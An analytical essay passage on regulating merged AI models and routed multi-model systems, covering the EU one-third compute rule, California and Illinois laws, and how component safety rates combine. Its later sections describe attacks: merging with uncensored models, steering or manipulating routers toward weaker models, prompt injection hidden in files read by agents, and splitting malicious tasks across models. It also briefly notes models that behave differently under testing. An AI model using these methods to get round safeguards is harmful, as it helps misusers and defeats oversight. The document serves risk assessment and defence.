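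Their list of modifications leaves out merging, as does the Joint Research Centre study. They would generally treat a distilled model as new, partly because it may behave differently from the model it imitates, which is also true of many merges. They also reject the idea that a small modification is automatically minor, since even brief fine-tuning can cause a model to misbehave in unexpected ways. They would therefore add a structured look at what could go wrong to the proposed rule, under which a modification counts only if it uses a third of the original compute.

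Finding the source of a fault doesn't show whether the merge is acceptable. In the running example, joint testing would probably trace most of the merge's unsafe answers to parent B, but knowing that wouldn't make the merge any safer for its users.

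## Compute rules and developers' triggers for re-evaluation

The one-third rule that Hacker and Holweg wanted to supplement now appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain when someone who changes another developer's model becomes the provider of the result. The provider is the party that the AI Act holds responsible for a model. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

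### The one-third rule

Under the guidelines, a "downstream modifier" becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Significance is hard to judge, so the Commission offers an indicator that a modifier can calculate:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute use a fixed figure instead. This figure is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it isn't. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and developers use roughly 10²³ to train a model with a billion parameters.

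Averaging takes far less compute than these thresholds. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text). The guidelines' formula for estimating training compute, 6 × weights × tokens, gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the one-third threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Averaging two fine-tuned versions of the model takes two multiplications and one addition per weight, or 2.4 × 10¹⁰ operations, which is ten trillion times below the threshold. An evolutionary search needs more because it has to test each candidate merge. But testing 1,000 merges on 1,000 questions, with about 500 tokens each, would take roughly 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is still 30,000 times below the threshold.

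A modifier who didn't know how many tokens the developer had used would have to use the fixed limit of 3.3 × 10²², about a seventh of the true one. The lower limit could matter to someone planning a long training run, but a merge would fall well below both.

The rule fits merging badly because the Commission assumes that modifying a model typically means training it on more data, which merging doesn't involve.

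A modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the changes and summarising the data used to make them. For a merge, that summary could be almost empty, even though the merged model may depend heavily on data that none of its parents' developers described. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the duties to assess and reduce that risk.

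It is not entirely clear how much weight the one-third figure carries. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed a third of the original compute, but the guidelines call the figure indicative and make significant change the underlying test. Under that wording, a merge that greatly increased a model's abilities could make someone a provider even if it used negligible compute. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) also treats the figure as one indicator among possible others. On this reading, the modifier would need some way to measure the change, such as the capability profiles in the Joint Research Centre study.

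The July 2025 text still seems to be current. CERRE's June 2026 policy paper, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, cites it for the rule on modifiers. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a newer Q&A from the AI Office, which adds that responsibility can shift depending on the level of modification and who has operational control over the resulting system.

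### Whose compute counts

An annex to the guidelines explains how to count training compute, including for merged models. If a developer creates a model by merging or averaging weights, "the training compute used to train the combined model weights should be included" in the new model's cumulative training compute. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if this total exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

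The annex doesn't say whether the parents' compute also counts as "used for the modification" under the one-third rule. Suppose parents A and B each start from the 8-billion-weight model and have 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning. If someone treats A as the original and merges B into it, there are at least three ways to count:

| Compute counted as the modification | Operations | Share of A's training compute | Over a third? |
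|---|---|---|---|
| Only the averaging | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ | Practically 0% | No |
| The averaging and B's fine-tuning | About 10²¹ | 0.13% | No |
| All the training behind B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 100% | Yes |

The first reading fits the words "used for the modification" best, because the modifier only did the averaging. The third would count almost every merge of two similar models as a new model, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's expectation that few modifications currently meet the criterion. The second is a reasonable compromise, but it wouldn't cover a merge with an uncensored model, since removing a model's refusals takes little training.

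The rule also assumes there is one original model. Suppose B had 6 trillion tokens of further training instead of 20 billion. On the second reading, someone who merges B into A has added 40% of A's compute and is over the threshold, while someone who merges A into B has added about 0.1% of B's compute and is far below it. If they use the same merge weights, they get the same model, so the legal result would depend on which parent they call the original.

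For systemic risk, the parents' compute clearly counts, and a merge could exceed 10²⁵ operations when none of its parents did. For example, if training a base model took 6 × 10²⁴ operations and fine-tuning three versions of it took another 1.5 × 10²⁴ each, each version has a total of 7.5 × 10²⁴. Merging all three gives a total of 1.05 × 10²⁵, even if the developer counts the base model's training only once.

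With two parents, the total depends on whether the base's compute is counted once or twice. It is 9 × 10²⁴ if counted once and 1.5 × 10²⁵ if counted twice. The annex doesn't address this, but counting it once seems right because the base was trained only once. Estimates may be off by up to 30%, so even the lower total is close enough to the threshold to worry a careful developer.

Under these two rules, a model merged by an outsider could be over 10²⁵, and so presumed to have systemic risk, while the outsider is under the one-third line and so may not be its provider. None of the parent models' developers would have made a model with systemic risk themselves.

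The annex also treats merging differently from distillation. A developer who merges several specialist models has to count all the compute used to train them, but one who trains a single model to imitate the same specialists does not. The compute for generating any private training text does count. A developer close to 10²⁵ could therefore have a legal reason to prefer distillation, even if the two methods produced equally dangerous models.

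### Responsibility for merges below the line

The law firm Orrick concludes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that if a modification doesn't make the modifier a provider, responsibility for it implicitly stays with the original provider. That provider may not know about the change, because the Act doesn't require modifiers to report it to them. Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to demand reports and audit rights, but warns that extra terms could conflict with an open-source licence.

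Merging makes this worse because the resulting model has several original providers. If three companies' models are merged, each company could argue that the merged model is mostly someone else's.

One exception could cover many merges. According to Orrick, someone who modifies a model may become its provider by putting the modified model on the market under their own name or trademark, which is how people commonly publish merges. However, the AI Act's definition of putting a model on the market requires commercial activity, even if the model is free. A start-up that sells access to its merge would probably meet that definition, but a hobbyist who uploads one for fun might not.

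Orrick points out that the guidelines don't say whether a modifier's successive changes add up towards the one-third threshold, and recommends keeping a running total. But a running total of compute would stay near zero for merges, however many rounds there were. A periodic check would suit merges better. CERRE proposes that regulators could require one for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, to see whether a series of small updates has amounted to a substantial modification. A developer could do the same for merges by comparing the latest one with the original model.

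Endal and colleagues offer modifiers two approaches. A cautious modifier treats any adaptation as a possible trigger and documents it, while a pragmatic one accepts a provider's duties only if the change clearly alters the model's behaviour, generality or risk, or exceeds the compute threshold. The cautious approach seems better for merges, since recording the parent models and the merge recipe takes only minutes.

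### When a developer merges its own models

The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original developer. The guidelines say that techniques such as merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so they define a model broadly. A model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run and includes everything the provider later does to the model, even after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) summarises the provider's own further development as "never a new model".

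An earlier draft was stricter. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, it would have treated a provider's own modification as a distinct model if it used more than about 3 × 10²¹ operations. That rule still would not have covered merging itself, though it might have covered the training of large specialist models beforehand.

The broad definition makes sense for merges that are a routine part of training. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* reports that averaging checkpoints from a steady phase of training improved models, the largest of which had more than 100 billion weights. The averages also predicted how a model would perform after the final phase, in which training steps get smaller, so developers could save compute by not running that phase each time. *Practical Guidelines for Model Merging in LLMs Pre-Training*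 also found consistent gains during the steady phase, but much smaller ones once the steps began to shrink. A developer using these methods might make dozens of merges in a single run, and requiring a separate legal file for each would be unreasonable.

The definition is less convincing for a company that merges finished specialist models, as Cohere did for Command A. Those models had different skills, and the merged model could behave very differently from any of them. The case is even less clear when a company merges its own model with a downloaded one, because it is both developing its own model and modifying someone else's.

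However, an old test result may no longer apply even if the model is legally the same. Under the guidelines, providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk continuously throughout the lifecycle, with more thorough measures at regular intervals and before key decisions. Releasing a merge of several specialists looks like such a decision. The company avoids registering a second model, but it still needs evidence about the weights it will release.

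### The case for compute rules

Despite these problems, compute's main advantage is that it is easy to measure. The Commission argues that compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. It admits that this number is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and says it may take benchmarks into account in future.

Developers can also estimate compute before they start training. Because companies plan large runs in advance, the guidelines expect them to make this estimate and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations. Tests of a model's abilities cannot give a warning that early because there is no model to test yet. Compute is also unaffected by a model's ability to recognise a test and behave differently during it.

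A simple rule especially helps small developers. Someone who merges two models at home can immediately see that they are below the one-third threshold, without hiring a lawyer or running an expensive safety evaluation. If everyone who merged models became a new provider, thousands of hobbyists could take on legal duties, mostly for models that hardly anyone uses.

The main objection is that compute is a poor measure of some of the changes that matter most. Endal and colleagues write that the threshold may miss modifications that use little compute but substantially alter a model's risks, and that modifiers may struggle to estimate the original model's compute. They add that these limitations came up in the public consultation and that the AI Office acknowledged them. Merging clearly illustrates the first problem, because a merged model can lose refusals or gain abilities that neither parent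 had.

The Commission gives developers who make large modifications the full duties for systemic risk, arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such changes. This suggests that providers can foresee the effects of smaller ones. That may be true of light fine-tuning, but a provider can't foresee which of thousands of public models somebody will average with its own.

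Compute therefore seems useful for deciding which developers deserve attention before anyone has run a test, but much less useful for deciding whether a particular merge still meets an old threshold. A regulator could keep the one-third rule for ordinary training and judge merges by the guidelines' underlying test of significant change. Judging merges this way would be more work for the regulator and less predictable for developers, so it might be best reserved for merges that include at least one model with systemic risk.

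### Modified models in US state law

US state laws also start with a compute threshold, but a higher one. California's SB 53 covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that this total includes later fine-tuning and modifications as well as the initial training.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). This wording doesn't mention how much compute the modification took. A company that merged two of its own frontier models could therefore have to publish a new report, whereas under the EU guidelines the merged model would still count as the same model.

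An older Californian law may apply to much smaller merges. According to the summary at the start of the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the older law requires developers to publish documentation about their training data before they make a generative AI system, or a substantial modification to one, available to Californians. The summary mentions no compute threshold for that law. Someone releasing a merge might need information about training data that only the parent models' developers have.

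Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, with the same 10²⁶ threshold. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, counts compute from the original training run, later training, and any other "material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier model. Merging could plausibly be a material modification, but the phrase "the developer applies" leaves it unclear whether the total includes fine-tuning that a different company did on one of the parent models before the merge.

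The bill also defines a frontier developer as a person who trains, or starts training, a frontier model. Someone who downloads two such models and averages them has arguably trained nothing, even though more than 10²⁶ operations may have gone into the merged model. Under an Illinois Senate amendment, the original developer wouldn't be responsible for an unaffiliated person's "modified or derivative version", and that person would count as a frontier developer if they met the definition for that version. The definition in the engrossed bill doesn't contain this passage, so anyone relying on it should check that it is in the signed Act.

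Illinois's Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's amended RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the definitions of catastrophic risk in Illinois, New York and California as virtually identical. They cover events such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The states could still treat a merge differently, depending on how each law defines a model, a developer and a modification.

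Unlike the other two laws, the Illinois law requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Each audit at least gives an outsider a chance to ask what the company has merged since the last one.

### Triggers in companies' own policies

Companies also decide for themselves when to evaluate a model again. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage catastrophic risks. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54%.

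Many of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, and don't make clear who has the final say. Under such a policy, a company could skip a new evaluation of a merged model without breaking any commitment. Some companies have also weakened their commitments without explaining why, so outsiders should check the latest version of a framework before relying on any of its triggers.

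SB 53 may unintentionally encourage vague policies. Stelling and colleagues report that the law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promises to test every merge of finished models before release and then skips a test, the violation is easy to prove, so that promise carries much more legal risk than a promise to test "as appropriate."

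The next table compares five possible triggers. It is a tool for analysis and doesn't reproduce any company's policy.

| Trigger for a new evaluation | Assessed chat model merged with a downloaded specialist | Average of the last few checkpoints of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute has doubled | Rarely met | Not met |
| Six months have passed | Met only if the date happens to fall then | The same |
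| Quick tests show a jump in ability | Met if they cover the ability that rose | Unlikely to be met |
| The company is about to release a new version | Met | Met |
| Any weight has changed | Met | Met |

The compute trigger is weak even if the company counts all of the parents' training. In the earlier example, merging three fine-tuned models raised the total from 6 × 10²⁴ operations for the base to 1.05 × 10²⁵, an increase of 75%. A calendar trigger can leave a merge untested for months. Testing after any change to the weights would cover every merge, but a developer that merges checkpoints throughout training would have to test constantly.

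Quick tests look like a good compromise, but for merges they have to cover refusals as well as abilities. Stelling and colleagues describe a good framework as a set of if-then rules under which a model that reaches a given level of risk must have safeguards to match. Merging a model with an uncensored one could weaken its safeguards without making it more capable.

A trigger based on what goes into the merge would avoid some of these problems. A company could require a full evaluation whenever a merge includes a model it hasn't assessed or combines models fine-tuned for different purposes. It could require a shorter check when a merge averages neighbouring checkpoints. As with a compute rule, the company would know which requirement applied before running any tests.

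The timing of evaluation also matters. Cohere used two rounds of merging for Command A, and a full evaluation after the first would have tested a model that Cohere then trained further and merged again. A developer working this way can use early tests to decide what to train next, but it needs to run its release tests after the last merge and any training that follows.

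## Thresholds for systems that keep their component models separate

A blended system runs its component models unchanged, so a developer can often calculate its unsafe-response rate from the components' rates. For a merged model, the same calculation gives only a forecast. The blended system's rate also depends on which model answers which request, and users can sometimes influence that.

### How these systems choose a model

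OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's testing and risks, describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The choice depended on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller "mini" models handled further queries.

Other systems choose a model at random. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a chat system from Chai Research that picked one of three small models this way for each reply. Each model received the whole conversation so far, including the other models' replies. In tests on real users, the blend kept people engaged for longer than any of its three components or the much bigger GPT-3.5.

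With answer selection, several models answer the same request and software picks one of the answers, perhaps by a vote or a score.

In a fallback system, a second model replaces the usual one only for certain requests. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers it instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

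### The average rate

If exactly one component answers each request, the system's unsafe-response rate is:

system's rate = (share of harmful requests sent to A × A's rate on those requests) + (share sent to B × B's rate on those requests)

In the invented example, parent A gives harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests and parent B to 12%. If a router sends 70% of requests to A and 30% to B, regardless of content, the system's rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 12% = 5.0%, which just meets the base model's limit of 5%. Moving another 10% of all requests from A to B adds one percentage point to the system's rate.

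The formula uses each parent's share of harmful requests, which can differ from its share of all traffic. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested routers that chose between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, a weaker model that is easy to jailbreak. The routers sent most of the harmful test prompts to Mistral-7B. If 90% of harmful requests went to parent B, the system's rate would be 11%, even if B still handled only 30% of all traffic.

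The formula also needs each component's rate on the requests it actually receives. Suppose 80% of harmful requests are about fraud and 20% about chemistry:

| Model | Unsafe on fraud | Unsafe on chemistry | Unsafe overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| Parent B | 14% | 4% | 12% |

A router that sends fraud to A and chemistry to B gives a rate of 1.6%, which is safer than A alone. A router that sends fraud to B and chemistry to A gives 12.4%, which is worse than B alone. Someone who used the overall rates would have predicted 4% for the first router and 10% for the second.

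In a random blend, a model's behaviour may also depend on what another model has already written. Parent A might refuse a request at the start of a conversation but comply after parent B has given half an answer. Lu and colleagues measured engagement and retention, not safety, so their results don't show how often this happens. A developer would have to test the blend itself over whole conversations.

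The average can also change without any change to the models. OpenAI, for example, trained its router continuously on signals such as when users switched models. A developer who relies on a 70:30 split should therefore keep measuring it, and treat a rise in B's share of harmful requests as a reason to re-evaluate the system.

### Whether routing makes a system safer

A random split can't be safer than sending every request to the safest component, so a developer needs some other reason to include B, such as cost or ability. A router that chooses a model based on the request could in principle be safer than any single model.

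Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, tested this with results from 44 models on 393 harmful requests. These are the average rates of harmful answers for 200 pairs of models:

| Way of choosing between two models | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| At random | 33.2% |
| Router that predicts harm from the request | 22.4% |
| Always the safer model of the pair | 21.6% |
| Perfect choice for every request | 15.7% |

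The router was much safer than random choice but slightly less safe than the better model alone. The safest model may have other drawbacks, however, as the safest of all 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

The comparison also depends on how the evaluator identifies the safer model. In another experiment, Bhatti and Vaddina trained routers on some categories of harmful request and tested them on others. The router's average rate was 22.3%. A single model chosen using the test results had a rate of 18.7%, while one chosen using only the training categories had a rate of 23.0%. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the router would fail against the first model and pass against the second. The second model is the fairer baseline because test results aren't available when a model has to be chosen.

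Even that small advantage came almost entirely from choosing a good single model. On unfamiliar categories, the tuned routers nearly always sent every request to the same model. When the training data included every category, they used both models more often and beat even the single model chosen with hindsight. A router's good safety score may therefore not hold for new kinds of misuse.

### Average exposure and determined misuse

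A user who can steer requests to parent B faces a rate of 12%, however little traffic B normally gets. Steering may take no technical skill if the product has a menu of models or switches models when a user reaches a usage limit. Users can also manipulate the router by how they word a request. *RerouteGuard* (2026) found that such attacks sent more harmful requests to the less safe model and made jailbreaks more successful.

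Component models can differ widely in safety even within one company's product. On one set of jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, OpenAI's results imply unsafe-response rates of 0.5% for GPT-5's reasoning model and 6.6% for its fast model. If each model received half of these prompts, the average rate would be about 3.6%, but the rate for someone who used only the fast model would be nearly twice that.

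Choosing models at random doesn't give much protection either, because a user can try again. With a 30% chance of reaching B each time, someone who asks five times has an 83% chance of reaching it at least once.

Some products show answers from several models side by side. If model A answers 2% of requests unsafely and model B 12%, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one of the two answers is unsafe is 1 − 0.98 × 0.88, or 13.8%. The independence assumption matters little here, because the chance is 12% if B fails on every request that A fails on, and 14% if they never fail on the same request.

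Each of these rates answers a different question about the same two models:

| Concern | Suitable figure | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm from ordinary use | Average weighted by harmful traffic | 5.0% |
| A user who can steer requests | Rate of the least safe component within reach | 12% |
| A user who sees both answers | Chance that at least one is unsafe | 13.8% |

The average suits harms that add up over many users, such as abusive language or bad advice. The higher figures are more appropriate for help with a serious attack, because someone determined to misuse the system needs only one useful answer and will look for the weakest component. If the 5% limit is meant to protect against such a person, the system fails by a wide margin even though its average is acceptable. These are constructions for analysis, and there seems to be no published rule for converting components'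 rates into a limit for a routed system.

### When the system selects an answer

When a system selects one of its components' answers, its failure rate is very uncertain even if the components' rates are known. A selector that always picks a safe answer when there is one fails only when both models fail. If A and B fail independently, that rate is 2% × 12%, or 0.24%. A selector that picks the most detailed answer might choose the unsafe one whenever there is one, which would give a rate of 13.8%.

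Independence matters much more for the good selector. If every request that defeats A also defeats B, the selector's failure rate is 2%, about eight times what it would be if failures were independent. Real models seem to share many failures. In the 200 pairs tested by Bhatti and Vaddina, both models failed on 15.7% of requests, compared with about 11% expected from independent failures. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) mapped the vulnerable behaviours of five models and found that any two shared between 48% and 69% of their combined total.

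One reason may be that some harmful answers are easy to get from almost any model. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studied several defences around the same model and found that they tended to fail on the same requests. The difficulty of eliciting each behaviour from the undefended model accounted for 71% of this association.

Adding more models helps less than comparisons between pairs suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models. All of them got the same 5.2% wrong, but a statistical model based on how pairs of models failed together predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% amounts to only 17 problems, and failing at maths is different from failing to refuse. A developer with several components can count the harmful requests that all of them fail to refuse, instead of relying on a prediction from pairs.

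### Fallback to a safer model

Fallback can make a system safer by sending risky requests to a different model. Suppose parent B normally answers, but a classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and passes them to parent A. If each model keeps its usual rate on the requests it receives, the system's rate is 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.0%, which is under the limit.

However, requests disguised well enough to get past the classifier may also be more likely to get a harmful answer from B. If B answers 40% of the missed requests harmfully, the system's rate rises to 5.8%, even though the classifier still catches 90%. Testing B and the classifier separately could miss this increase.

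Anthropic reports that over 1,000 hours of testing in an outside bug bounty for Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly any request. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such attacks completely.

The choice of fallback model also affects the rate. Blocking a request instead of passing it to A would lower the rate in the example from 3.0% to 1.2%, but users whose harmless requests were blocked would get no answer. Some products let the user decide. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes automatic switching after a block as an option users can turn on. For such products, the developer should calculate a separate rate for each setting.

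Bhatti and Vaddina show how an attack can affect the two models differently, using AI agents that read files containing hidden malicious instructions. An attacker who chose among ready-made attack templates could lower the share of cases in which GPT-5.4 flagged the instructions from 22.6% to 3.0%. They then used recorded runs to simulate a system that handed the task to another model whenever the first model failed to flag a problem. The attack sent more tasks to the fallback model, and the estimated harm rose or fell depending on which model was the fallback. A drop in the flagging rate therefore doesn't by itself show whether the whole system became more dangerous.

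### Capability thresholds for blended systems

Averaging across component models is unsuitable for capability thresholds. If a system sends 99% of its traffic to a harmless model and 1% to one that can help build a biological weapon, the system can still provide that help. As with a merged model, the most capable component therefore sets a minimum classification for the whole system, as long as users can reach that component.

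OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5 is consistent with this. As a precaution, it treated the reasoning model as having "High" biological and chemical capability, which required stronger safeguards. It kept that classification even though a less capable model answered most questions. The safeguards covered all traffic to the reasoning model, to a version of it that used extra computing power in parallel, and to the smaller reasoning model.

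The most capable component can differ from one danger to another. In simulated attacks on computer networks, GPT-5's smaller reasoning model did noticeably better than the full-sized one, so testing only the largest model would have understated what the system could do. With hints, the smaller model was the first model to complete the simulated attack on an online retailer, although OpenAI judged that no GPT-5 model reached its High level for cybersecurity.

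A fallback model shouldn't lower a system's classification, because it protects people only while the classifier that sends requests to it works. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights but different safeguards. Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 to assess the model's underlying abilities and Fable 5.1 to assess what the public will encounter. It judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. That judgement applies to the model itself, even though Anthropic passes many biology questions from Fable 5.1 users to Opus models.

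Several components together may also outperform the best one. On a hard test of expert knowledge, Chen found that the best of 15 models answered 85% of questions correctly, while at least one of the 15 was right on 97% of them. A router can't easily exploit that gap, because the question gives little indication of which model will get it right. A person who can check the answers can exploit it more easily. Someone writing an attack program, for example, could run each model's version and keep the one that works.

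Users can also divide a task between models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a capable, well-aligned model and the easy but malicious parts to a weaker, less aligned one. The combination produced hacking scripts and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone. The capable model never has to give a harmful answer, so testing it for refusals wouldn't reveal the problem.

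The developer can't fully prevent this, since users can bring in a model from elsewhere, but a product that already contains both kinds of model makes it easier. Testers should therefore start from the classification of the most capable component, then try to complete dangerous tasks with the whole system, including by passing one model's work to another.
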